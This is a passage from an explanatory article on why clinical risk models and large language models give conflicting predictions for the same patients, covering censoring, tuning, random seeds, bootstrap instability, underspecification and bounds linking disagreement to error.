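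Bias from ignoring censoring probably explains most of the downward shift. The three ranges above lie entirely below QRISK3's figure of 9.5%, whereas unbiased but imprecise models should fall on both sides of it. The calibration plots also support this explanation, since models that ignored censoring predicted risks below the observed rates. This bias could produce many decision flips by itself. If a model ranked patients exactly as QRISK3 does but halved every risk, everyone with a QRISK3 risk between 7.5% and 15% would fall below the threshold.

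Little of this disagreement was visible in the summary measures, since the C statistic depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Li and colleagues also point to similar Brier scores of about 0.03, but a score that low is easy to reach when few patients have a recorded outcome. If 3% of patients have one, a model that predicts a 3% risk for everyone scores 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029.

The reclassification figures also seem to mix several kinds of model. About 94,000 patients (the 13.6%) would move up, but the neural network almost never gave a higher risk than QRISK3, so most of those upward moves must come from other models. The 57.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the flip rate between QRISK3 and any particular alternative.

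Among patients whom QRISK3 placed at about 10% risk, the random forest's highest prediction was 3.2 times its lowest, the neural network's 3.0 times and the logistic regression's 2.6 times. Multiplying all of a model's predictions by a constant to correct their average wouldn't change these ratios.

Even that may overstate the disagreement between sound models. Younger patients left their practices more often, so ignoring censoring probably lowered their predicted risks more than older patients', which would widen the range. Li and colleagues report that removing censored patients changed the size of the predictions but not their variability. This suggests that some of the spread has other causes, although removing those patients also introduces bias, as in the example.

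Li and colleagues concluded that ordinary machine learning and logistic models are unsuitable for predicting long-term risks unless they account for censoring. They left out survival forests, which do account for it, because the software couldn't handle so many patients.

### Survival models that all account for censoring

*A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on smaller datasets. All six account for censoring and for competing risks, which are events that rule out the outcome of interest. For example, a woman who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of breast cancer, and a model that treats her as lost to follow-up will overestimate the risk of death from breast cancer.

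Three of the models were regressions, one was a survival forest and two were neural networks (DeSurv and DeepHit). In the study's main example, they predicted the five-year risk of death from breast cancer for 1,936 patients. All six used the same nine predictors and were always tested on held-out patients. AUCs at five years ranged from 0.71 to 0.74, and each model's average prediction was close to the observed rate.

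The three regressions gave almost perfectly correlated predictions. The forest and the networks differed more from the regressions and from each other, and DeepHit differed most. Models from different families can therefore disagree even when all of them account for censoring.

It is harder to say how much the models' disagreement would matter to patients, because Sierra and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which doesn't show whether one model gives consistently higher risks than another. In another of their datasets, with 50,000 breast cancer patients from US cancer registries, the forest and both networks gave systematically higher risks than the regressions.

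### Suspected clots at a 2% threshold

In the clot study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, an ultrasound scan showed whether each patient had a clot at the time, so there was no censoring. The data came from eight earlier diagnostic studies, and 1,146 of the 6,087 patients (19%) had a clot. All five models used age, sex, d-dimer, previous clots, active cancer and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely as a clot.

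The paper reports each model's sensitivity (the share of patients with a clot who were flagged) and specificity (the share of patients without a clot who were not flagged). These figures and the number of clots are enough to estimate how many patients each model placed below the 2% threshold for a scan.

| Model | AUC | Patients below 2% | Clots among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | about 1,550 (25%) | about 25 (2%) |
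| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 0 | – |
| Neural network | 0.84 | about 3,900 (64%) | about 200 (5%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0 | – |
| Random forest | 0.81 | about 4,200 (69%) | about 220 (5%) |

The three models with an AUC of 0.84 would lead to very different care. Under ridge regression, every patient would get a scan, while under ordinary logistic regression about a quarter would not. These two models differ only in the penalty on the weights, which probably explains the gap, because shrinking the weights pulls low predicted risks up towards the average of 19%.

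The network would spare nearly two-thirds of patients. Even if logistic regression flagged every patient the network did, the two would still disagree on roughly 39% of patients.

Yusufujiang and colleagues report that the network was well calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% clot rate among the patients it placed below 2%. Either the network's lowest predictions were much too low, or the published results contain an error, such as a different threshold for this model. An error is plausible because they also describe the network's predictions as highly correlated with those of logistic regression. Two well-calibrated models with highly correlated predictions should place similar numbers of patients below 2%.

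This study held out no patients, which matters little for the two regressions because it had more than 20 times the 266 patients required by a standard calculation. It could matter more for the random forest. The random forest and the support vector machine were also clearly miscalibrated, so recalibrating them might remove some of their disagreements with the other models.

The paper warns that some popular ways of tuning a model can harm its calibration even when its discrimination is good.

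### Changing only the tuning criterion

Tuning means choosing the settings that a method doesn't learn from the data, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The software tries many combinations and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen criterion, often the AUC. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* (Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of criterion matters.

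The researchers used Dutch general practice records to predict dementia within five years, lung cancer within three years, and colorectal cancer within a year of a first record of anaemia. For each outcome, they tuned four methods with 15 criteria, for 180 models in total. The methods were a single decision tree and three kinds of boosting, which combines many simple models built one after another. They trained all the models for an outcome on the same patients with the same candidate predictors, and tested them on a held-out quarter of the patients.

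In one example, a patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5% to 51% across gradient boosting models that differed only in their tuning criterion. The paper gives the outcome as colorectal cancer but discusses the example under the dementia task, so it isn't clear which outcome the risks are for.

Vereijken and colleagues set each model's classification threshold at its own average predicted risk, then counted how often the other models classified patients the same way as the model tuned for AUC. Agreement was mostly above 70%. They describe this as about 13,000 of the 43,342 lung cancer test patients receiving a different classification, but that is 30% of the test set, which corresponds to a model with exactly 70% agreement. For most of the models, the number would be lower.

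Some of the 180 models were also less accurate than others. With AdaBoost, one of the boosting methods, three of the criteria led to the best discrimination but the worst calibration, and the other models had AUCs at least 10% lower. Gradient boosting gives a fairer test because its overall performance often changed little with the criterion, while its predictions for individuals still varied. But each criterion produced only one model per outcome, so the comparison doesn't show how much the predictions would vary if only the random seed changed.

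### Language models given identical cases

Doctors and patients now also describe cases to large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind products such as ChatGPT. Studies of these models usually compare recommendations, not predicted risks, so they can count conflicting decisions but can't check calibration.

*Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may later bleed. Doctors can treat an aneurysm, which carries its own risks, or monitor it with scans. The researchers gave the same case descriptions to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran each case five times on each model and used that model's majority answer.

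Each model gave the same answer all five times in 81% to 84% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed on whether to treat in 62 of the 67 cases (kappa 0.85). Claude agreed with ChatGPT in 57 cases (kappa 0.69) and with Gemini in 56 (kappa 0.67). The three models were not unanimous in 13 cases (19%). Claude differed from the other two in eight of those, and in seven of the eight it recommended monitoring when they recommended treatment.

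Each of the three models matched the hospital specialist team's decision on whether to treat in 72% to 75% of cases, so they were about equally accurate by that standard. But the team often had relevant information that the case descriptions left out, such as a diagnosis of dementia or heart disease. This was true of all ten cases in which all three models recommended treatment and the team chose monitoring.

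With only 67 patients, the differences in agreement between pairs of models are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.71 to 0.97 for ChatGPT and Gemini and 0.48 to 0.84 for Gemini and Claude. Taking the majority of five answers removes some of the variation between runs, so someone who asked two of these models once each would probably get conflicting advice a little more often than the study found.

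In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short hospital cases with no clear right answer and ran each one five times through each of six models. The models split on all four, but some of the splits may be due to chance. In one case, the question was whether a patient who had to stop a blood thinner before a procedure should get a short-acting substitute. Five models recommended against it and Grok 3 recommended it, but only in three of its five runs. That is the lowest consistency possible for a yes/no question over five runs, so another five runs could easily have made the models unanimous.

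In another case, the models split three to three on whether to discharge a patient after a small rise in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Chance is a less likely explanation here, because each model gave the same answer in at least four of its five runs. Part of this disagreement came from Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently misapplying the definition of acute kidney injury.

Two models from the same company can agree less than two models from different companies. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) compared ten versions of language models on ambiguous cases. Kappa was 0.01 between two versions of Mistral, but 0.835 between the advanced versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

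### What remains when calibration and outcome definitions match

Disagreement can be very large when models differ in their definitions and hospitals as well as their method. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their method, the hospital that supplied the training patients, the definition of tumour size and the handling of missing values. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the predictions for a patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, even though the average AUC was above 0.9. When only the sample of training patients varied, this span averaged 4 points.

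In *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) used six methods to train models on the same 5,909 patients, with the same predictors and definitions, and tested them on 3,199 later patients. All the patients had surgery, and laboratory examination of the tumour established the diagnosis. Because not every hospital measures CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, the researchers built one set of six models with it and another without it. In the set with CA125, the AUC for telling benign from malignant tumours was 0.92 for four of the methods, 0.90 for ridge regression and 0.89 for a support vector machine.

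The six models still gave many patients very different risks. The highest and lowest estimated probabilities of a benign tumour differed by at least 20 percentage points for 29% of patients, and by at least 30 points for 16%. At the usual threshold for referral to a cancer centre, a 10% risk of malignancy, the flip rate between pairs of models ranged from 3% to 30%.

Miscalibration accounts for some of this disagreement. The 30% figure came from comparing a neural network with the support vector machine, which was the worst calibrated of the six methods. The support vector machine also contributes to the 29% of patients with a gap of 20 points or more, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for well-calibrated models.

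The 3% disagreement was between the network and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting and one of the best-calibrated methods. It is the lowest figure from 30 comparisons, 15 in each set, so it probably understates how much a typical well-calibrated pair disagrees. A better estimate would require recalibrating all the models before comparing them.

Two refits of the same method might also disagree about a few per cent of patients, so a 3% flip rate may not reflect a difference between the methods. Even so, at that rate two models would disagree about whether to refer nearly 100 of these 3,199 patients to a cancer centre. Overall results give little basis for choosing between the models. Ledger and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts correct referrals and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary ones. At the 10% threshold, it was 0.33 or 0.34 for every model.

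## Where the disagreement comes from

A conflict between two models can come from the patients who happened to be in the training data, the random seed, the model family or the pipeline. The pipeline is everything else in the path from raw records to predictions, including tuning, software and the handling of missing values. A study can isolate one of these sources by changing it and keeping the other three fixed.

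| Source | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | Draw a new sample of the same size | Seed, family and pipeline |
| Random seed | Train again with a new seed | Training patients, family and pipeline |
| Pipeline | Change one step, such as how to fill in missing values | Training patients, seed, family and all other steps |
| Model family | Replace the forest with a network | Training patients, coding of variables and handling of missing values |

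The effect of model family is the hardest to isolate because some settings in one method have no counterpart in the other. For example, a neural network has no setting for the number of trees, and the same seed produces unrelated random choices in a random forest and a neural network. The solution is to average over many refits.

Suppose a hospital draws 20 new samples of its training patients and fits five random forests and five neural networks to each. For any one patient, the predictions of five networks trained on the same sample differ because of the random seed. The average prediction of all ten models varies from sample to sample, mostly because of which patients were drawn. The average forest prediction differs from the average network prediction mostly because of the model family, including how the hospital tuned each family.

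This design uses one hospital's records, so it can't reveal every source of disagreement. Barreñada and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in their patients and practices, and may define or measure predictors and outcomes differently.

### The training sample

Riley and Collins define four levels of stability, from the whole population down to the individual. They illustrate these levels with the simulation mentioned earlier, repeated at several sample sizes. Half the population has the outcome, and only one of the eleven predictors matters. At each sample size, 1,000 models predict risks for the same 100,000 people. The models are regressions with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets some to zero.

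- Level 1 is the average predicted risk. With 100 training patients, 95% of the models had an average between 42% and 58%. With 5,000, the range was 49% to 51%.
- Level 2 is the whole distribution of predicted risks. Two models trained on different samples of 100 could give noticeably different distributions. When the distribution varies this much, any one model's risks are likely to be miscalibrated.
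- Level 3 is the average risk in a subgroup. Among people with low values of the predictor that mattered, it was mostly between 10% and 30%, depending on the sample of 100.
- Level 4 is the risk of an individual. Even with 5,000 training patients, predictions for a person with a true risk of 50% could be about 10 percentage points too high or too low.

A model's average predicted risk can be stable even when its predictions for individual patients are not, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In one simulation, 385 patients were enough to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, but predictions for individuals still varied widely.

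A real hospital has only one training sample and doesn't know anyone's true risk. It can imitate new samples with the bootstrap, which draws patients from the existing data with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The procedure that Riley and Collins recommend has seven steps:

1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of every patient in the training data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample with as many patients as the original data.
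3. Build a new model on that sample, repeating the original development process as exactly as possible, including any tuning and selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.
6. Store each patient's original prediction together with all their bootstrap predictions.
7. Summarise how far the bootstrap predictions are from the original ones.

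For a forest or a network, step 3 should use the same seed every time if the aim is to isolate the effect of the sample. Otherwise the results also include the effect of the seed.

The main summary is the prediction instability plot. It plots each patient as a column of points, with the original prediction on the horizontal axis and all the bootstrap predictions on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the columns are short and lie close to the diagonal. Two lines mark the middle 95% of the predictions. The mean absolute prediction error is the average distance between a patient's bootstrap predictions and the original one. Despite its name, it measures variation, not error against a known truth.

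To measure instability in decisions, Riley and Collins propose the classification instability index, the share of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. If the original model gives a patient a 9% risk and 30 of 100 bootstrap models give 10% or more, the index at a 10% threshold is 30%. Unlike the pairwise flip rate, the index compares the bootstrap models only with the original model, which is the one in use.

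In the GUSTO-I heart attack data, disagreement between models depends strongly on sample size. Riley and Collins fitted regressions with seven predictors to all 40,830 patients and to random subsets. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) used eight predictors and a different subset, which had 500 patients.

| Training patients | Deaths | Method | Average difference from the original prediction | Largest average for one patient |
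|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | 2,851 | Logistic regression | 0.27 points | 2 points |
| 752 | 53 | Lasso regression | 1.9 points | mostly below 10 points |
| 500 | 35 | Lasso regression | 2.3 points | 14 points |
| 300 | 21 | Logistic regression | 3 points | 17 points |

An average difference of 3 points is considerable when only 7% of these patients died, and the differences were much larger for some patients. With 300 training patients, someone with an original risk of 50% had bootstrap predictions from 10% to 80%. For a patient at 20%, Riley and colleagues found bootstrap predictions from about 0% to 80% with 500 training patients, compared with 15% to 25% with all 40,830.

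The disagreement did not show up in the C statistic, which was 0.82 for the model trained on 500 patients and 0.80 for the one trained on all patients, each measured on its own training data. When Riley and colleagues applied the bootstrap models from the small sample to the original 500 patients, 95% of the C statistics were between 0.77 and 0.82.

The effect on decisions was smaller than the range of predictions suggests. With 500 training patients and a 10% threshold, some patients with an original prediction of 20% had a classification instability index of about 15–20%. With the full data, the index was small except for patients very close to the threshold.

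The bootstrap resamples only the patients in the original sample, so if a small sample contains no young women who died, no bootstrap sample will contain one either. Riley and colleagues warn that with small, unrepresentative samples the method may underestimate instability.

### The random seed

Changing only the seed shows how much a prediction depends on chance during training. Miller and Blume simulated patients with five predictors, three of which affected the outcome. They refitted each type of model 100 times on new samples of patients, then 100 times on a single sample with only the seed changed. They applied every model to the same 10,000 test patients.

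When models were trained on different samples of 500 patients, the middle 95% of predictions for patients with a true risk of 40–50% spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for a neural network with two hidden layers. When only the random seed changed, the network's range was about 14 points and the regression's was zero, because the regression's solver finds the same best fit every time.

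Miller and Blume conclude that for large networks the effect of the seed is "comparable" to that of resampling the entire training set. Their tables support this only in part. The figures below are for patients with a true risk of 40–50%, and the regression is one they trained by stochastic gradient descent, as they did the networks.

| Model | Training patients | Range with new samples | Range with new seeds only | Second range as a share of the first |
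|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 500 | 49.1 points | 13.7 points | 28% |
| Two-layer network | 5,000 | 15.4 points | 9.3 points | 60% |
| One-layer network | 500 | 38.9 points | 10.7 points | 28% |
| One-layer network | 5,000 | 12.8 points | 6.9 points | 54% |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 500 | 24.0 points | 8.3 points | 35% |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 5,000 | 11.4 points | 10.5 points | 92% |

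With 500 patients, the seed's effect on the networks is only slightly more than a quarter of the sample's, so the two are hard to call comparable. Comparing ranges also overstates the seed's contribution, because independent sources of variation combine by adding their variances, which are proportional to the squares of the ranges. If the refits on new samples also used new seeds, the seed accounted for roughly 8% of the two-layer network's variance with 500 patients and 36% with 5,000.

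The claim fits the larger sample better because more data mainly reduces the variation caused by which patients are sampled. With ten times as many patients, the two-layer network's range across samples shrank by a factor of 3.2, almost exactly the square root of ten that statistical theory would suggest. Its range across seeds fell by only a third. The seed may therefore be one of the main remaining sources of variation for a hospital with a large database. However, the seed results for each sample size come from a single training set, so another set of 500 patients might give a somewhat different figure.

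The two ranges match most closely for a logistic regression with just six parameters, which is evidence against the idea that the seed matters because networks are so large. With 5,000 patients, the seed changed this regression's predictions more than the two-layer network's. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights after each small random batch of patients, so it can stop near the best fit without reaching it. A different solver removes the seed's effect on the regression but can't do so for the network, which has many different solutions that fit about equally well.

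The seed had less effect on decisions. At the simulation's threshold of about 53%, two networks trained on different samples of 500 conflicted 40% of the time for patients with a true risk of 40–50%, compared with 6% for two networks that differed only in their seed. Seed-only conflicts were rare for patients with a true risk below 30% or above 70%. In the heart attack data, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but much of that variation didn't change the decision because these patients were far above the 7% threshold.

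The simulation also favoured regression because its outcomes came from a logistic regression model, so a network's extra flexibility was of little use. By contrast, Lockfisch and colleagues found that extra capacity reduced conflicting predictions in medical tasks where larger models were more accurate. A large network is therefore not necessarily less consistent than a small one.

A network's random seed usually controls several things, including the initial weights, the order of the training data and the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Apicella and colleagues varied each of these three while fixing the other two. On tabular data, varying all three together gave similar results to varying the initial weights alone, so the weights were probably the main source of disagreement. On images, the effects of the three sources differed much less. None of the datasets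 was clinical, but the method would work equally well on patient records.

The earlier study *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) showed how seeds can affect a hospital's list of high-risk patients. The researchers used records of 1.6 million Stanford patients to predict four kinds of emergency admission within 30 days. They trained each network and each logistic regression ten times with different seeds, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of patient pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

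| Admission | τ between regressions | τ between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Heart failure | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A τ of 0.59 means that two networks rank about one pair in five in opposite orders. Diabetes was also the rarest outcome, with 701 positive cases among five million monthly predictions, so the networks had few positive examples to learn from. For lung disease, the networks were slightly more consistent than the regressions, which is another reason not to treat instability as a fixed property of a model family.

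If a care manager can call only 30 patients a month, the random seed used in training can change who gets a call. Across ten networks for emergency admissions, the share of men and women in the top 30 varied by 10 percentage points on average. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues then replaced each network with the average of ten networks. The variation fell to 5 points and τ rose to 0.98, as expected if much of the disagreement was random noise from training.

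### Pipeline choices

A single software setting can matter as much as the choice of method. Riley and Collins trained random forests on the same 752 heart attack patients they used for their lasso regression. With the software's default settings, which let the trees grow to any depth, the average difference between bootstrap and original predictions was 4.7 points. Patients with an original risk of 10% had bootstrap predictions from 0% to 50%. Limiting the trees to a depth of three reduced the average difference to 1.9 points, the same as for the lasso. Someone who compared only the default forest with the lasso might have blamed the model family for the extra instability.

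Part of the default forest's instability may come from how it was tested. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, and a deep tree tends to give a patient it was trained on a risk close to that patient's outcome. A patient's predicted risk can therefore swing depending on whether they were in the sample. Applying the bootstrap models to held-out patients avoids this problem.

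Automatic tuning made the forest less stable than either fixed choice, because the best-scoring settings can change from one sample to the next. *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* (2025) reports a similar trade-off across 21 benchmark datasets and six methods, including random forests. Tuning improved performance but made predictions differ more, most of all for XGBoost.

Even trying to fix calibration can increase disagreement. When Riley and Collins set aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the depth-three forest, only 452 remained for training, and the average difference rose from 1.9 to 4.5 points. The recalibration was also imprecise because it used so few patients.

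Missing data can also cause disagreement, because two models may receive different values for the same patient. One team might replace a missing blood result with the average, while another estimates it from the patient's age and diagnoses. To test for this, a hospital can give both models the same completed records and check whether they disagree less. It can also compare how often the models disagree on patients with complete records and on those with missing values.

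The method used to fill in missing values can also change how much equally good models disagree. In *Data as a Lever* (2025), the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24% depending on the method. Some of those methods were designed to raise or lower disagreement, so the difference between two standard methods may be smaller.

Software can change a prediction even when the fitted model is the same, for example if one package counts the votes of a random forest's trees and another averages the outcome rates in their leaves. Hardware can also change results. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues note that parallel calculations can finish in a different order each time, so two runs with the same seed may not match. The quickest check is to run the same code twice without changing anything.

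Riley and colleagues mention that a modeller could choose at random from several plausible methods in step 3 of the bootstrap, although they think this is usually unnecessary. Doing so would show the total spread that a modeller's preferences could produce, but not which preference was responsible, so a hospital trying to explain a conflict should change one step at a time.

### Why forests and networks generalise differently

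Forests and networks tend to agree best where the training data contain many similar patients, because both can then get close to the observed outcome rate. Where similar patients are scarce, the prediction depends more on how each method generalizes from less similar ones.

A decision tree gives the same risk to every patient in a leaf, so its predictions change in steps. A random forest averages hundreds of trees. If many of them split at age 60, the forest's predicted risk might jump from 12% at 59 to 16% at 61, then stay flat for several years. A neural network's prediction changes continuously and might rise from 13.6% to 14.4% over the same two years. The forest's prediction would then be lower than the network's at 59 and higher at 61, even if the two models agree on average.

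The gap can become much larger outside the range of the training data. Suppose the oldest training patient was 85, and both models give an 85-year-old a risk of 20%. A 95-year-old with otherwise identical values falls on the same side of every age split, so the forest still predicts 20%. The logistic regression's predicted risk keeps changing with age. If each year adds 0.07 to the total that goes into the S-shaped function, the risk at 95 is 33%.

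A network's predictions for patients outside the range of its training data depend on its hidden units. The widely used ReLU unit outputs zero below a cut-off and rises in a straight line above it. Far enough from the training data, the total that a ReLU network converts into a risk also follows a straight line, so the risk usually continues towards 0% or 100%. With S-shaped hidden units, the risk levels off. In either case, the training data contain no similar patients against which to check the prediction.

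Trees and networks also differ in how they handle interactions between features. A tree can represent an interaction easily, for example by splitting on kidney function only among patients over 70. But the software normally picks each split for its immediate benefit, so it can miss two features that matter only in combination. In the example by Marx and colleagues, the outcome occurs only when exactly one of two features is present, and neither feature is useful alone. With twenty other features available, a tree may never split on both. A network adjusts all its weights together and can learn the combination, although it may need data from many patients.

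Rare categories can produce the most extreme conflicts. Suppose 10 of 5,000 training patients have a rare genetic condition, and 6 of those 10 have the outcome, compared with 10% of otherwise similar patients. If each leaf in the forest must contain at least 20 patients, the ten can't be separated into their own leaf, and their predicted risk may stay near 10%. An unpenalized logistic regression with a separate term for the condition will predict an average risk of 60% for the ten, matching their observed rate. A network's prediction could fall anywhere between, depending on its penalty and how long it is trained. With only ten patients, the observed 60% is a very uncertain estimate.

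To check whether a difference comes from the model family, the hospital can compare the forests' average prediction for each patient with the networks' average. If the averages are close, most of the disagreement between any two individual models comes from the sample or the seed. If the averages differ, the hospital should try several reasonable settings for each method, since the default forest above shows that the effect of a setting can easily be mistaken for a difference between families.

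### Underspecification

When the data don't determine how a model should treat unfamiliar patients, two models can perform equally well in testing and then behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

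In an underspecified pipeline, some models fail and others don't, whereas models that learn the same flaw from their data would probably fail together. In one study of skin cancer, for example, surgeons had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a network relied on those marks. Any accurate model trained on such images would likely do the same. D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by retraining models with small changes, usually just to the random seed, and giving them stress tests, which evaluate them under conditions that the standard test doesn't cover.

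The first medical example used ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting weights in the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. This difference remained after a statistical adjustment for sample size, so the smaller number of images from the new camera (287, compared with 3,712) doesn't fully explain it. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration for the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration for the new one.

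The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten networks had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. Chance could explain this for every type tested except type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03). The researchers tested four types, however, and describe the type IV result as exploratory.

In the third example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using hospital records of 703,782 US veterans. Recurrent networks process a record step by step in time order. The 15 networks covered three kinds of internal unit, with five seeds for each, and all performed similarly on the standard test. Doctors often order extra blood tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them, so a network can learn from the timing of a test as well as from its result.

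The researchers tested how much the networks relied on timing by shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to kidney injury. Performance fell by different amounts in different networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. The test doesn't perfectly isolate reliance on timing, because kidney function itself varies during the day and the removed blood tests contained some medical information. Still, a network trained without the time stamps performed just as well on the standard test, so the original task didn't require them.

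Linear models can be underspecified too. In the fourth example, 1,000 linear models predicted eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can replace another, and each model used a different selection. The models performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. Performance in the first group was a poor predictor of performance in the second (rank correlation 0.14).

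A random forest and a neural network that agree closely on a hospital's usual patients may still disagree after the hospital buys a new scanner or changes when it takes blood. The hospital can test for this in advance by comparing the models on records from another site or period, or by changing one input at a time. It should include several versions of each model, trained with different random seeds, since a single network may be unusually sensitive or robust.

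### Matching patterns to causes

How two models disagree suggests where to look first for the cause. Plotting their paired predictions against each other, and then against each input, usually shows one or more of these patterns.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One model gives higher risks to nearly everyone | Miscalibration, a different outcome definition, different handling of censoring, or training data with a different outcome rate | Compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate, adjust its constant on separate patients and measure the gap again |
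| The models diverge at very high or low values of an input | Flat predictions from the forest and continued predictions from the network or regression | Mark the range of the training data on the plot, then refit both models without the most extreme patients |
| Predictions scatter on both sides of the threshold | The seed or the training sample | Refit with new seeds on the same patients, then with one seed on bootstrap samples, and compare flips within and between families |
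| The models diverge in one subgroup | Few training patients, a rare category, missing values or an interaction that one model lacks | Compare complete and incomplete records, add the interaction to a regression, and refit on bootstrap samples |

A uniform shift may not look uniform in percentage points. Adding 0.7 to the total inside a logistic regression raises a 2% risk to 4%, but a 40% risk to 57%. The hospital should therefore plot the gap in log-odds, log(risk / (1 − risk)), where a difference in the constant appears as a flat line.

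When models diverge at extreme values, refitting them without the extreme patients can show the cause and also test how well each method extrapolates. If the hospital trains both models only on patients under 75, it can apply them to patients aged 75 to 85, whose outcomes it already knows. If the predictions now start to diverge at 75, that suggests extrapolation is the cause. Comparing the predictions with the outcomes then shows which method extrapolated better over those ten years, but not which would do better at 95.

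Estimating how much disagreement comes from random variation in predictions near the threshold requires the baseline of refits described earlier. If two random forests trained with different seeds disagree much less often than a forest and a neural network do, the next comparison should be between the forests' average predictions and the networks' average predictions across refits.

A hospital that checks 40 subgroups will probably find a large gap by chance in at least one of the smallest, so it should look for the same gap in a second set of patients before trying to explain it. If the gap is still there, the hospital can test the cause by adding more patients from that subgroup to the training data. If the gap then shrinks, it probably came from having too few of those patients, but if it persists, the model family or the pipeline is a more likely cause.

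## What disagreement and agreement say about error

When two models disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the outcome yet. Their combined error is at least as large as the difference between their predictions. Agreement puts no upper limit on their error, because both models can make the same mistake.

### The smallest error that a conflict allows

Suppose two models classify every patient as yes or no and differ on a share d of them. Each patient either has the outcome or doesn't, so whenever the models differ, exactly one is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong about a share s of patients, then

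e₁ + e₂ = d + 2s

Shared errors count twice because they are part of both error rates. Since s can't be negative, the two error rates add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more.

In the ovarian tumour study by Ledger and colleagues, a neural network and a support vector machine classified 30% of patients differently at the 10% threshold. The models' error rates must therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one model misclassified 15% of patients or more.

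The two models' error rates can add up to much more than their rate of disagreement. In the invented clinic with 400 patients and a 15% threshold, model A is wrong about 180 patients: 160 it selects for treatment who don't have the outcome, and 20 it leaves untreated who do. Model B is also wrong about 180. The two error rates add up to 90%, although the models differ on only 50% of patients. The other 40 points come from 80 patients whom both models misclassify, and who therefore count toward both error rates. Comparing the models can't reveal these shared errors.

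For predicted risks, the comparison is with the patient's true risk p, which here means the outcome rate among all patients with the same profile. If the models predict a and b, and m is the midpoint between them, then

[(a − p)² + (b − p)²] / 2 = (a − b)²/4 + (p − m)²

The last term can't be negative, so the average squared distance from the true risk is at least (a − b)²/4. For predictions of 10% and 20%, this minimum is 0.0025, the square of 5 percentage points. For the patient in the clot study with predictions of 3% from the forest and 37% from the network, it is 0.0289, the square of 17 points. At least one of those predictions is therefore off by 17 points or more.

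Neither bound shows which model is wrong, since swapping the models leaves both formulas unchanged. If the clot patient's true risk was 3%, the forest was right and the network was 34 points too high. If it was 37%, the forest was 34 points too low. If it was 60%, both were far too low.

When one model is refit many times, the refits' average squared distance from a patient's true risk equals the variance of their predictions plus the squared distance between their average prediction and the true risk. If 100 refits have a standard deviation of 8 points for one patient, their root-mean-square error for that patient is at least 8 points. If they all predict the same risk, the variance is zero, but their shared prediction can still be any distance from the true risk.

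### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Under one condition, disagreement gives both a minimum and an estimate for the error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image-recognition networks and measured how often each pair disagreed on new images. Two networks that are each wrong 34% of the time could disagree on 0% to 68% of images, but the measured disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

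Networks trained on 10,000 small photographs of everyday objects had an average error rate of 33.7% and an average disagreement rate of 30.7% when only their starting weights differed. When the networks were trained on different photographs, the rates were 34.1% and 35.4%. If the two rates were also this close for clinical models, a hospital could estimate a model's error rate from disagreement without waiting for patient outcomes.

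To see why the two rates can match, imagine a large pool of networks trained with different seeds. Take all the patients for whom a share q of the networks vote yes. Two networks drawn at random conflict if one votes yes and the other no, which has probability

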